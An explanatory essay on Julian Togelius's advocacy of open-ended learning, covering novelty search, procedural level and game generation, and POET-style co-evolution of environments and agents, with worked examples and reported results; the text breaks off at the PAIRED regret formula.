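# Julian Togelius on open-ended learning as a route to more capable AI

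## What Togelius means by open-ended learning, and what he takes from Kenneth Stanley

Open-ended learning is a way of training AI in which new problems keep appearing as agents learn to solve earlier ones. An agent is a program that observes a situation and acts in it, and its environment is the world it acts in, including the rules and rewards. Researchers usually build an environment, such as a chess board, a racing track or a fixed set of Atari games, and then leave it unchanged. In open-ended learning, the environment changes along with the agent. Proponents hope that agents trained this way will generalize, or do well on tasks they haven't seen before, because a fixed set of tricks will soon fail if new problems keep appearing.

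Julian Togelius, a computer scientist with a first degree in philosophy, has argued for versions of this idea for about a decade. His author biography in Togelius and Yannakakis (2023), *Choose Your Weapon*, lists his main interests as playing many video games with one system, modelling players, fair benchmarks for AI, and procedural content generation (making game levels, rules or worlds by algorithm instead of by hand). He was then at New York University and had co-founded modl.ai, a game-testing company. On 10 November 2026, Togelius (2026) wrote in *Advice for young researchers* that he was moving to a new university and recruiting an entire lab, and described his field as "AI for games/creativity/open-endedness".

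### From testing on games to learning in them

Togelius came to games through robotics. As a doctoral student he wanted to build robots that would evolve better behaviour from their mistakes, but each robot would have had to attempt each task thousands of times, each attempt would have taken minutes, and the robots usually broke. Video games run inside a computer, often much faster than real time. Togelius (2016) pointed out in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* that they also demand more than board games do. A Super Mario player, for example, needs quick reactions but also has to plan a route, weigh risks and predict where the enemies will be. Ten years later, he gave another reason in *AI and video games (with Julian Togelius)*, an interview with the podcast host Eric Seufert. Following the game designer Raph Koster, he said that games are fun because people learn as they play,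 so a well-designed game teaches people to play it.

Togelius's main complaint about his own field, also in the 2016 chapter, concerns competitions he and others had run in which researchers' programs played a particular game. The winning programs got better nearly every year, but the AI in them often did not. In a car-racing contest, the early winners evolved neural networks to steer. Later winners mostly kept the car on the track with hand-written rules and used learning only to pick up the shape of the track, which was good engineering but revealed very little about intelligence in general.

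Togelius started from a definition by the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who describe intelligence as roughly an agent's average performance over all possible problems, with simpler problems counting for more. Nobody can run that test, because there are infinitely many problems. He argued that the closest workable test is to give an agent problems that its designer has not seen. A collection of old Atari games does not qualify, because the games are finite in number and well known, so researchers can tune a system to each one. He wanted "an endless supply of new games" and concluded that software would have to make them.

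At that point, the generated games served mainly as tests. In open-ended learning, the same generation methods also have to provide the training, which is a much bigger task.

### The argument of the 2024 book

Togelius set out the wider case in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), a short book for general readers from MIT Press. In his release-day blog post, *Artificial General Intelligence (the book) is here!* (2024), he called artificial general intelligence (AGI) "a confused and confusing idea", largely because we do not know what intelligence or generality means. In much of the book, he tries to find out how far one can get without knowing this.

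Amore (2025), in the review *Julian Togelius, Artificial General Intelligence*, traces Togelius's argument with quotations. Togelius considers the intuitive definition of general intelligence as the capacity to solve all possible problems, but no test can cover them all, as he had pointed out in 2016. Definitions based on the capacity to *learn* to solve problems also have a flaw, because any actual test of learning tends to be narrow. Humans don't provide a standard of generality either. From the perspective of animal cognition, Togelius writes, human intelligence looks like "yet another idiosyncratic set of cognitive abilities", evolved for survival in one ecological niche, and it seems general to us because we have it.

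Togelius uses "AGI" as a relative term, for systems significantly more generally capable than today's, and gives up on saying what it "really" means. This modest definition lets the discussion proceed, but the standard rises with every advance, so nobody could use the definition to decide that the work was finished. That may not matter much to a reader who wants to know how to make AI *more* general.

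The book then focuses on two methods. One is the foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then use for many tasks. Language models are the most familiar example. They learn by self-supervision, which means that the model predicts the next piece of text and the training text shows whether the prediction was right. Togelius explains that this works so widely because people can rephrase many tasks as text completion. The drawbacks that Amore reports from the book include bias, unreliability, and weak reasoning and mathematics.

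The last of those has not held up well, as Togelius has acknowledged. In his November 2026 post, he wrote that in two years AI agents had gone from mediocre coding and terrible mathematics to being, in some senses, superhuman at both. He was less impressed by their research. Whether given an idea or asked to find one, an agent in his field typically produced a solid but "quite boring" paper that made incremental progress on a minor problem. This is one researcher's impression, but it suggests that his reservations about foundation models have shifted from whether they can solve problems to whether the problems they pick are worth solving.

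The other method, in the book's eighth chapter, is "Open-ended Learning in Virtual Worlds". As Amore describes it, the designer pairs agents, or "societies of agents", with generators that create increasingly difficult problems in different environments, and the agents progressively learn to solve them. Kosarev's review, *New from Gaidar Institute Press*, instead emphasizes a system that formulates its own goals and develops by something like evolution in a simulated world. Both reviewers report that Togelius considers open-ended learning and foundation models the most promising approaches. The book presents them as two routes to more general AI, and its case for open-ended learning does not depend on foundation models failing.

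### Stanley's case against ambitious goals

The idea of learning without a fixed endpoint owes a great deal to Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist who worked for years on evolutionary algorithms. These programs keep a population of candidate solutions, copy the better ones with random changes, and repeat. "Better" normally means a higher score on a fitness function, which measures how close a candidate comes to the goal.

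Stanley objects that following this score can lead a search away from its goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, use the example of a Chinese finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart seems the most direct way to free them, but you have to push them together first. A search that rewarded only greater distance between the fingers would discard this necessary move. Such a move is a stepping stone, an intermediate discovery that makes a later one possible, often without resembling it. Computer scientists call a problem deceptive when following the score leads to a dead end.

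This problem gets worse as goals become more ambitious. A solution that scores slightly better is probably on the way to a nearby goal, but the steps needed to reach a remote goal may look nothing like it, and nobody can list them beforehand. Lehman and Stanley write in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that the more ambitious the objective, the less informative its gradient, meaning the direction in which the score improves.

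Stanley's favourite counterexample is natural evolution. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) describe evolution on Earth as "a single run of a single algorithm that invented all of nature". It had no target, and after billions of years it still has not stopped. Ordinary evolutionary algorithms run for perhaps a couple of days, then converge on an answer or get stuck. They lack open-endedness, the capacity to keep producing new and interesting things without a fixed final goal. The analogy is suggestive, but it does not show how to engineer such a process. Stanley, Lehman and Soros say themselves that nobody had yet programmed one with anything like evolution's inventiveness.

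### Novelty search in a maze

Lehman and Stanley did have an algorithm that captured part of the idea. Novelty search is an evolutionary search that rewards behaviour for being different, not for nearing a goal. The researcher first decides how to describe a behaviour as a point in some space, and how to measure the distance between two such points. The novelty of a candidate $x$ is then its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

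$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour, taken from the current population and an archive of earlier candidates that were highly novel when they appeared. A candidate with a high $\rho$ behaves in a way few others have, so it gets to reproduce. Without the archive, the search could return to old behaviour and score it as new.

The main test was a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network controlled the robot, which had distance sensors and a rough compass towards the goal. Goal-directed search scored each robot by how close it was to the goal when time ran out. Novelty search compared robots only by where they ended up, using the squared distance between their end points.

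An example with made-up numbers shows how the two rules can select different robots. The goal is at (10, 10), with a dead end just below it on the other side of a wall. Three earlier robots finished in that dead end, at (10, 7), (9, 8) and (9, 7). Now robot A finishes at (10, 8) and robot B at (2, 9), on the left, where the real route runs. A is 2 units from the goal and B is about 8, so goal-directed search breeds from A, and the population becomes more concentrated in the dead end. For novelty search with $k = 3$, A's squared distances to the earlier robots are 1, 1 and 2, an average of about 1.3. B's are 50, 53 and 68, an average of 57, so novelty search breeds from B. Once enough robots have finished near B, that region is no longer novel either, and novelty search rewards robots that get further along. Eventually the goal is among the only places left unvisited.

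On the harder of two mazes, novelty search produced a robot that reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs. Goal-directed search did so in 3 runs and random selection of parents in 4, so selecting robots by their distance to the goal worked no better than selecting them at random. On the easier maze, novelty search and goal-directed search both succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, compared with 56,334 for goal-directed search. Random selection solved that maze in only 21 of 40 runs, which is good evidence that novelty search is doing more than searching at random.

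Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so the result shows that goals can mislead a search badly, but not how often they do. They found a similar advantage for novelty search in a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk, which strengthens the case because walking is a standard control problem and much less contrived than the maze. To test the method's limits, they also removed two outer walls so that robots could drive off into empty space. Robots could then keep ending up somewhere new without learning anything about mazes, and novelty search succeeded in just 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than the 2 of 100 for goal-directed search.

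Novelty search also depends on how a robot's behaviour is described. Recording the robot's position 200 times along the way instead of once at the end did no significant harm. Dividing the maze into only 16 squares made the search about three times slower, but it still found solutions. When behaviour was described only by distance from the goal, a robot in the dead end and one on the far side of the wall could count as the same, and success fell to 11 of 40 runs. So novelty search removes the goal, but somebody still has to decide which differences count. That is easy in a maze, but Stanley and colleagues concede that it is difficult in general, because whether something is an innovation may depend on who is looking and what they care about. For example, bicycle gears are an invention only if there are hills and people who want to climb them.

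### Where the two part ways

Novelty search has a more basic limit if the aim is learning that never ends. The maze stays the same, so once robots have ended their runs in every corner of it, there is nothing new left to find. Togelius's own addition is a generative game environment that would grow more complicated as the agent improved, a project the AI company GoodAI funded in 2022. GoodAI's *Learning to Learn with Video Games* (2022) explains that open-ended algorithms quickly stall in fixed environments once they have solved the challenges there. In Togelius's design, a game that used to reward the agent for collecting some item might later reward it only under certain conditions and punish it under others. The project drew on POET, a method by Stanley and others for evolving environments together with the agents that solve them. Where and how to add the complications was still an open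 research question.

Togelius and Stanley discussed open-endedness at length on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, in *#81 JULIAN TOGELIUS, Prof. KEN STANLEY* (2022). The podcast noted that they recorded the episode in March 2022, and it came out that November. The running order reflects their shared interests in creativity, overfitting in reinforcement learning, preserving diversity, what a population of agents contributes, and whether interesting things have to become more complex. The episode's references include *Abandoning Objectives* and Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence.

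Their differences come out better in the notes that Kevin Frans, a master's student at MIT, took at a workshop on open-ended learning where both men spoke. Stanley called the design of environments a deep field that researchers still need to understand, and asked what it is about our universe that has let it sustain open-endedness for so long. Togelius replied, more or less, that some people already know part of the answer. The designers of games like *Skyrim* and *Elden Ring* have worked out a set of heuristics for good open-ended experiences. Stanley is after a general principle, and Togelius is readier to borrow from a craft. (A game that keeps a person absorbed for two hundred hours is not obviously one that keeps a learning algorithm improving, so the borrowing needs testing.)

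When asked to imagine a working open-ended simulation in ten years, Togelius compared it to a coral reef. It would be extremely diverse, full of pretty colours, and have good numbers on every metric, but he would not understand what was going on. Stanley thought of creatures in a nature-like world, but also of theorem proving and of agents among people on the web, and like Togelius he did not describe a single very clever agent.

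Togelius and Stanley also want open-endedness for somewhat different reasons. Stanley and his colleagues see it as a grand challenge in its own right. It might produce new architecture, music and algorithms without end, and it "could even be a path to AI, or *the* path to AI", but intelligence would be one product among many. In his book, Togelius treats open-ended learning more narrowly, as a means to more general AI. He is bolder than Stanley about questioning the basic vocabulary. At the workshop he attacked the division of everything into an agent and an environment, asking why the player should have to be the agent, and what happens if the environment contains other agents or is itself the player.

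That question goes back at least to *Endless Frontiers?*, a talk Togelius gave in July 2020 at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In it he criticized the policies, or rules for choosing actions, that usually come out of reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect more reward. According to the abstract, policies trained on arcade-like games "overfit badly", meaning they learn the training cases so specifically that small changes make them fail. Researchers had by then measured this effect on generated levels. Togelius did not find it surprising, because the games had tightly defined tasks, fixed perspectives and mostly static worlds.

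Togelius warned that moving to open-world games, the apparent remedy, would not be easy, because the features that make a game a good benchmark also make the learned policy brittle. Presumably this is because a fair comparison between two systems needs a clear task, a fixed score and the same conditions every time, and an agent can score highly by learning those conditions and little else. Without them, the agent may have to learn something broader, but it is much harder to tell which system did better. This somewhat weakens the case for his own 2016 programme, in which he looked to games for fair and accurate tests. Generating new games for each test partly addresses the problem, since the games change while the scoring stays the same, but someone else still defines the agent's task.

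Togelius suggested that many of the most interesting opportunities would come from agents constructing their own challenges and environments. He cited work that used the same reinforcement learning set-up to play *SimCity*, the city-building game, and to develop game levels. The two tasks differ little for the learning algorithm, since the agent lays out a city in one and a level in the other. It is harder to say what would keep such an agent from setting itself problems that are trivial, impossible or dull.

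## Generating levels and games for agents to learn from

Game developers have long used software to create new challenges. *Rogue* (1980) builds a new dungeon for every game, because its creators wanted to play it without knowing what was coming. *Elite* (1984) fitted thousands of planets into a home computer's 64 kilobytes of memory by recreating each star system from a random number whenever the player arrived. As Risi and Togelius (2019) explain in *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation*, most commercial generators are constructive, meaning they follow fixed rules and run only once. They are fast and reliable, but the programmer has to know beforehand how to build a good level.

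### Searching for a level

The alternative is to make many levels, score them and breed new ones from the best. This is an ordinary evolutionary algorithm applied to levels instead of robots. Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues (2011) named the approach in *Search-based Procedural Content Generation*, a survey that Stanley co-wrote.

In a made-up example, a level has three rows of three cells, with the start (S) at top left and the exit (E) at bottom left. Each of the other seven cells is floor or wall, so seven binary digits can represent any level. The program varies a level by copying it and flipping one digit. It evaluates a level by counting the moves on the shortest route from start to exit, and gives 0 if there is no route. It then selects the levels with the highest scores and replaces the rest with altered copies of the ones it kept.

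```
S . .     S . .     S . .     S . .
. . .     # . .     # # .     # # #
E . .     E . .     E . .     E . .
```

  2         4         6         0
```

The open level on the left scores 2. One mutation puts a wall between the start and the exit, so the player has to go around it, and the score rises to 4. A second wall raises it to 6. A third closes the gap and the score drops to 0, so the program discards that copy and keeps its parent.

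Only 128 levels are possible here. Of these, 55 have no route, 64 have a route of two moves, 8 have a route of four, and one has a route of six. Search can reach that last level in two lucky mutations, whereas drawing levels at random would take 128 tries on average. But the score rewards only the length of the route, and the winning level is a single corridor in which the player has no decisions to make.

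Larger levels need a more carefully chosen representation. Listing every cell of a 100 by 100 maze takes 10,000 entries, which is too many for a lot of search algorithms. A random seed is a single number, but neighbouring seeds produce unrelated mazes, so searching through them is no better than guessing. Togelius and colleagues suggest representations between these two, such as a list of walls or of reusable patterns, where a small change to the list usually makes a small change to the maze.

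Evaluation is harder. A program can measure the level directly, send an artificial player through it, or collect reactions from people. The most relevant method for open-ended learning uses an artificial player that learns. Togelius and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber evolved rules for games resembling *Pac-Man* and scored each set of rules by how well an agent learned to play it. Impossible and trivial games scored low, and games that the agent could learn after some time scored high. This is a sensible definition of a good training problem, but it takes a lot of computation because every score requires its own training run.

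### Training an agent to build levels

Search also has to start again for each new level. *PCGRL* (Khalifa, Bontrager and colleagues, 2020), which Togelius co-wrote, moves most of that work into training by treating level design as a game. An agent starts with a grid of random tiles and changes at most one tile per step. It gets a reward for changes that bring the level closer to a stated goal and a penalty for changes that move it further away. The agent learns without human-made examples and, once trained, builds levels quickly.

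They gave the agent control in three different ways. In the "narrow" version, the system picks a cell and the agent decides what to put there. The "turtle" agent walks around the grid and edits as it goes, and the "wide" agent can change any cell. Each version learned to build mazes, simplified *Zelda* dungeons and levels for *Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing crates onto targets.

A level-designing agent like this could also overfit, learning one excellent level and building it every time, which would make it useless as a generator. To prevent this, Khalifa and colleagues let it change only 20% of the tiles during training, so that the result still depended on the random starting layout.

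The mazes worked well. The *Sokoban* agents were supposed to build levels needing at least 18 moves, but mostly built easier ones. With no limit on changes at test time, 86.7% of the narrow agents' levels were solvable, 88.3% of the turtle agents' and 67.5% of the wide agents'. Part of the problem was that the levels were checked by a quick solver that could only handle simple puzzles, so an agent that built a hard one would have got no credit for it.

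More recent work extends PCGRL but still needs a good reward. *PCGRLLM* (2025) uses a language model to write the reward function, and *Video Game Level Design as a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2025) divides level design among several agents. PCGRL also influenced generators that adapt to the agents learning from them.

### Whether varied levels reduce overfitting

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa, Togelius and colleagues tested whether agents train better on generated levels. They used simple versions of four arcade games: *Zelda* (find a key, then the door), *Solarfox* (collect gems and dodge bullets), *Frogs* (cross roads and rivers) and *Boulderdash* (collect gems among falling boulders). For each game they wrote a constructive level generator with a difficulty setting from 0 to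 1.

Some agents trained on one or a few human-made levels, and others got a new generated level in every episode. In the "progressive" version, difficulty started at 0, went up by 0.01 after each win and went down by 0.01 after each loss. If the agent wins with probability $p$, the expected change per episode is

$$0.01\,p - 0.01\,(1-p) = 0.01\,(2p-1),$$

which is zero when $p$ is one half. So the difficulty should settle around the point where the agent wins half its games, unless it reaches the top or bottom of the scale first.

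Agents trained on one level overfitted severely. Those trained on the first human-made *Zelda* level scored 6.97 out of 8 on it, but between −0.58 and 0.07 on the other four, mostly worse than pressing buttons at random. The table gives the scores of agents trained only on generated levels, averaged over the five human-made levels of each game.

| Game | Random play | Trained at full difficulty | Trained at progressive difficulty | Maximum |
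|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zelda* | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| *Solarfox* | −2.5 | 28.4 | 17.3 | 46.0 |
| *Frogs* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *Boulderdash* | 2.0 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 50.0 |

*Solarfox* is the clearest success, although the full-difficulty figure comes from a single trained agent. In *Frogs*, agents trained progressively won 57% of the hardest generated levels, while those trained at full difficulty from the start won none. Neither kind of agent won any human-made levels. One of those levels has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces, but Justesen and colleagues could not fully explain the other failures. In *Boulderdash*, boulders and enemies kept killing the progressive agent, so its difficulty got stuck at about 0.2 and it never trained on hard levels. On the human-made levels, it did slightly worse than random play.

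One *Zelda* comparison weakens the case for generated levels. Agents trained on four human-made levels scored 1.91 on the fifth, while the progressive agents scored 0.96 after the same amount of training. This is one level in one game, but it suggests that a few well-suited levels can be more useful for training than an endless supply of poorly suited ones. On the hardest generated levels the order reversed, with the progressive agents scoring 4.28 and the others 2.37. The generators could produce between $10^8$ and $10^{24}$ different levels per game, so the progressive agents were not short of levels.

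OpenAI's Procgen benchmark repeated the test on a larger scale. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built 16 games with generated levels for *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020), and two of the games drew on the earlier study. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on levels outside the set. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did much better on those levels than on new ones. Training on more levels narrowed the gap, but closing it took as many as 10,000 levels.

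In many of the games, scores on the training levels also went up once the set was large enough, even though there was more to memorize. Cobbe and colleagues think that a large set acts as an accidental curriculum, in which some levels prepare the agent for others. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, much as Atari games present them. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but randomizing the order showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

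Both studies are now dated. They trained fairly small networks from scratch, and Cobbe and colleagues already found that larger networks generalized better. Later generators also vary much more than the layout. For example, DeepMind's *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) uses a game space that contains cooperative games, hide and seek and a vast number of others. A series of small changes to a game's definition can turn it into a completely different game.

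### How critical is generated content?

Risi and Togelius concluded in their preprint that procedural content generation (PCG) has "an important role to play" in making machine learning more general. They made a stronger claim in the abstract of the published 2020 version, where they called PCG algorithms "critical to creating more general machine intelligence".

The evidence supports the preprint's wording better. Varied levels clearly reduce overfitting within a game, and both studies show that a fixed set of levels can make an agent look far more capable than it is. The best evidence that the benefit extends beyond generated environments comes from a robot hand that OpenAI trained in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube. As the hand improved, the simulation varied more. For example, the cube was 5.7 cm across at first and later ranged from 5.47 to 6.13 cm. The hand could sometimes solve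 a real cube, though it had trained only on simulated ones. But that is still one task, and mastering every possible *Zelda* level would not by itself teach an agent to play a different game such as *Sokoban*.

Calling PCG "critical" also implies that other routes would not lead to general intelligence, but none of these experiments compares PCG with another route. The claim is easier to defend because Risi and Togelius define PCG broadly. They count data augmentation, such as cropping training images or adding noise to them, as a simple form of it. If that counts, PCG is already a standard part of machine learning, but then we learn little about generated worlds from the claim. They also acknowledge that an agent may fail in situations too different from its simulated ones, and that generating complete games remained much harder than generating levels.

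### From levels to whole games

Togelius has since worked on that last problem. *GAVEL* (Todd, Piette and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, evolved board games written as short programs in a language called Ludii. The team trained a language model, CodeLlama, on 574 existing games by removing pieces of the rules and having it fill them in. To mutate a game, the system cut out a random piece and the model wrote a replacement.

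The search started from 14 games that the model had not seen in training, and sorted the resulting games by their features into a grid of 1,600 cells. The search kept a new game if its cell was empty or if the game was better than the one already there, so many kinds of game were preserved. *Procedural Content Generation* (2019), another paper Togelius co-wrote, had proposed this approach for game content under the name quality diversity.

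GAVEL ran the tests that needed the least compute first. Games that did not compile or could not start failed immediately. Next, players that moved at random played each remaining game 100 times, and the system rejected it if one side won far too often or if fewer than half the positions offered a choice of moves. Players that searched ahead then played the remaining games, and GAVEL used the results to compute six scores between 0 and 1, for properties such as balance, how often somebody won, and how reliably a searching player beat a random one. It combined these with a harmonic mean, which a single low score reduces much more than it reduces an ordinary average. For example, five scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.77 but a harmonic mean of only 0.39.

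One run of GAVEL produced 185 new variations, of which 130 were playable and met the minimum standard. Sixty-two games landed in cells where Ludii had no existing game, and 29 of those met the standard. Over three runs, GAVEL filled an average of 118 cells with playable games, compared with 89 when the same model made changes without evolutionary search. Its lead in the previously empty cells was not statistically significant.

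The best results sound like real games. In *YavaGo*, a player wins by getting five pieces in a row but loses by getting four in a row first, and can capture pieces by surrounding them, as in Go. Other games contained useless parts, such as dice that no rule used. Todd and colleagues hesitated to penalize these because they might be stepping stones to something better. They also say that passing the tests is far from enough to make a game interesting, and they relied on human experts to pick out the good ones.

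*PuzzleJAX* (Earle, Todd and colleagues, 2025), which Togelius co-authored, turns a collection of over 26,000 existing game files into a benchmark of more than 2,500 distinct environments. The files are written in PuzzleScript, a small language for puzzle games in which each rule replaces one local pattern with another. In *Sokoban*, for instance, when the player moves towards a crate in the next cell, a single rule moves the crate the same way. Because the rules are part of the file, a generator can change them as well as the layout. Earlier fast benchmarks generated new layouts but kept their rules more or less fixed.

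The new software ran the tested games 2 to 16 times faster than the original engine, and Earle and colleagues checked it by replaying solutions in both. On a small selection of games, plain tree search often beat both reinforcement learning and language models, though the language models were not recent. Reinforcement learning sometimes failed in the same way as goal-directed search in Lehman and Stanley's maze. In *Atlas Shrank*, the player has to reach a door by moving boulders to build stairs. Agents were rewarded for getting closer to the door, so they could end up directly below it, several floors down.

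People wrote the games in that benchmark, but a companion project tried generating them. In *ScriptDoctor*, Earle, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) had language models write complete PuzzleScript games and repair them using error messages and the results of an automatic player. In the main comparison, 93% of the games by OpenAI's o3-mini compiled, but only 20% had a solution longer than ten moves for every level. Newer models would probably do better on both measures. The most complex games tended to work despite broken rules, or even because of them, and an automatic player cannot distinguish a well-designed puzzle from one that works by accident. This problem may be harder to fix with a better model.

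Neither GAVEL nor PuzzleJAX has yet shown that its games make agents more general. GAVEL used its game-playing agents only to score games, and the reinforcement learning agents in PuzzleJAX trained on one game at a time. Justesen and colleagues trained agents on generated levels and tested them on other levels, but that step is still missing for whole games.

### The Riddle of Togelby

A generator varies only what its designer made variable. The *Frogs* generator could make an enormous number of levels, but none with a river in the starting row. A richer representation allows more variety, but most of what it can describe is broken or dull. Even in the three-by-three example, only one level in 128 needed six moves.

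At a meeting in 2017, Togelius asked whether there could be a representation in which "every way of filling it in yields a good game". In *The Riddle of Togelby*, Ashlock and Salge (2019) point out that a space containing only one good game is a trivial answer. The interesting question is how much variety a representation can keep while still producing good games. Random letters can spell any sentence but almost never do. Using random dictionary words instead produces far more sentences, but fewer different strings. In the small maze, the program could store only the number of walls, from zero to two, running from the left across the middle row. Every level would then have a route, but only three levels would be possible.

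Ashlock and Salge do not claim to have solved the problem, but they describe some useful techniques. One is to build the rules into the process that turns the description into a level. Their dungeon generator proposes rooms one after another and places only those that fit, so it never has to repair overlaps. Another is to search only among mixtures of examples that already work, as they do with rules for drawing caves. Staying close to good examples can also work for whole games. According to NYU Tandon's *AI generates playful, human-like games*, a team including Togelius built a model from nearly 100 games that people had invented in virtual rooms, and human raters could not tell the model's games from the ones people had invented.

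They count one outright success, in what they call a very limited domain. The player fits puzzle pieces onto a board of numbers, and each piece scores the sum or the product of the numbers it covers, whichever is higher. Rearranging the numbers under a piece does not change its score, and the pieces usually fit together in many ways, so one good puzzle can be turned into thousands or even millions of equally good ones.

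A million levels can all be equally good because they are variations of the same puzzle. A person might happily do one every morning, but an agent that has worked out how to solve one probably has little left to learn from the rest. So a level's value for training depends on what the agent can already do, as well as on how good the level is.

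## Letting problems and learners develop together

One way to match problems to agents' current abilities is to create each new problem by modifying one that an agent has just solved. The progressive difficulty setting of Justesen and colleagues came close to this, but it adjusted only a single difficulty value between a fixed minimum and maximum. In POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), problems can change in several ways at once, and many agents work on different problems in parallel.

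### How POET works

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) tested the method on a simulated two-legged robot that has to walk across a strip of terrain. A small neural network moves its hips and knees. The robot earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A terrain counts as solved if the robot reaches the far end with at least 230 points. A few numbers, such as stump height, gap width and ground roughness, describe each terrain.

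POET starts with flat ground and an untrained network, then repeats four steps:

1. It takes terrains whose agents score at least 200 and makes altered copies, for example with slightly wider gaps. Each new terrain comes with a copy of the old terrain's agent.
2. It tests that agent on the new terrain, and rejects the terrain if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among the rest, it gives priority to terrains unlike those it has already produced.
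3. It trains every agent on its own terrain.
4. From time to time, it tries each agent on all the other terrains. If an agent does better there than the terrain's own agent, either immediately or after one step of training, a copy of it takes over.

Suppose an agent scores 240 on low stumps, and POET makes three variants of that terrain. The agent scores 310 on the first, 20 on the second and 120 on the third. POET keeps only the third, where the agent makes some progress but still has a lot to learn. When there are too many terrains, POET retires the oldest.

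The fourth step mattered a great deal. In one run, an agent learned to shuffle across flat ground without fully standing up. POET then made a version with small stumps, where the crouching agent kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. When POET tried the standing agent on the flat ground again, it did better than the crouching one and replaced it. Thanks to what it had learned on the stumps, the standing agent reached 349 points on flat ground with further training, while the crouching agent reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

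### Comparing POET with direct training

Wang and colleagues trained new agents from scratch on five terrains that POET had solved, using the same learning algorithm and making five attempts at each. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the 230 needed. The agents typically walked up to a dangerous obstacle and stopped, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

Most of those five hard terrains had only one kind of obstacle, while the hardest class of terrain combined wide gaps, high stumps and very rough ground. The 2019 comparison tested POET against a step-by-step curriculum that led from flat ground towards the target terrain and used as much training as POET. The curriculum often managed the easiest of three classes but fell well short on the other two. Without transfers, POET solved no terrains in the hardest class.

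A year later, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, did test direct training on terrains from late in the process. From each of five runs, they chose the late terrain on which the agent had initially scored lowest. Neither of two standard learning algorithms solved any of the five, even with as much computation as POET had used.

All of these comparisons use terrains that POET had already solved, so it could not do worse than direct training. They are good evidence that the loop produces skills that direct training misses, but they do not show that POET is a good way to solve a terrain chosen in advance. POET might never produce anything like that terrain, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

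### Togelius's versions

In *Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents*, Dharna, Togelius and Soros (2020) explained why they tried POET on games. Walking is a fairly forgiving test because an agent earns a reward for every bit of forward movement. In many games, an agent has to do several things right before it earns any reward, and it also has to plan around enemies. They also pointed out that many standard game benchmarks are unsuitable because researchers cannot modify the games.

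Their system, PINSKY, starts with one level and adds, removes or moves objects. It rejects a level as too easy if an agent making random moves can win it, and as too hard if a planning program, which simulates possible moves before choosing one, cannot. The games were simple versions of *Zelda* and *Solar Fox*. In one version of *Zelda*, levels could have several doors, and the player had to take the key to all of them.

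| Game | Playable levels solved | Solved with revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| *Solar Fox* | 380 of 448 (85%) | not tested |
| *Zelda*, one door | 443 of 684 (65%) | 90% and 83% in two runs |
| *Zelda*, several doors | 173 of 1,353 (13%) | 29% |

The original *Zelda* reward was part of the problem. An agent could earn more by killing monsters than by winning, and one agent took the key, killed a monster and then kept swinging its sword forever. The revised reward gave nothing for monsters and more for winning quickly. It helped a lot, but agents still failed to solve most levels with several doors, even though the planning program had solved them all.

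Direct training failed on the late *Zelda* levels, as it had on POET's late terrains, but it solved a supposedly hard *Solar Fox* level. Dharna and colleagues also found no agent that could solve all the generated levels. Mutations mostly added objects and the system retired the oldest levels first, so the remaining levels included ones where the agent starts next to monsters and has to turn and attack immediately. The researchers concluded that moving agents between levels is not enough to make them generalize. With only one or two runs per setting, the percentages are rough, but the gap between one door and several is too large to be due to chance.

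Bontrager and Togelius (2020), in *Learning to Generate Levels From Nothing*, did without both the starting level and the planning program. One neural network designs complete *Zelda* levels and another learns to play them. The player gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so if it wins with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$U = p - (1-p) = 2p - 1.$$

$U$ is zero when the player wins half the time. The designer therefore learns to make levels for which the player's estimate of $U$ is close to zero, by minimizing the average of $U^2$. A level that the player expects to win 90% of the time has $U = 0.8$ and a penalty of 0.64. Because the estimate comes from a neural network, the designer can calculate which changes to a level would bring it closer to zero, instead of trying changes at random.

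The levels went from impossible to simple to very easy, whereas Bontrager and Togelius had expected them to start out simple, become interesting to people, and perhaps end up too hard for them. After 50 million frames of play, all the levels were winnable, but most were open rooms with a key, a door and no enemies. With more training, the designer tended to produce a single level over and over. A second version, which also learned from five human-made levels, imitated their style, but its levels were no harder.

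The designer had done what it was trained to do, since the player's average reward settled near zero. But the player was so weak that it lost half the time even on easy levels. Adapting the problems to the learner guarantees suitable difficulty, but the learner may still not improve.

In this set-up the level designer and the player both learn from their own errors, and each is part of the other's environment. This is an example of the blurred line between agent and environment that Togelius raised in his 2022 workshop talk. According to Frans's notes, Togelius illustrated the talk with Agent Smith from *The Matrix* and a diagram of the water cycle.

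### A second player as a yardstick

POET's limits of 50 and 300 points were set by hand for one walking task, PINSKY needed a planning program, and Bontrager and Togelius had to trust the player's opinion of its own chances. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, found a neat alternative called PAIRED. They trained two players, a protagonist and an antagonist, and rewarded the level generator for the difference between their scores:

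$$\text{regret} = U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{protagonist}).$$

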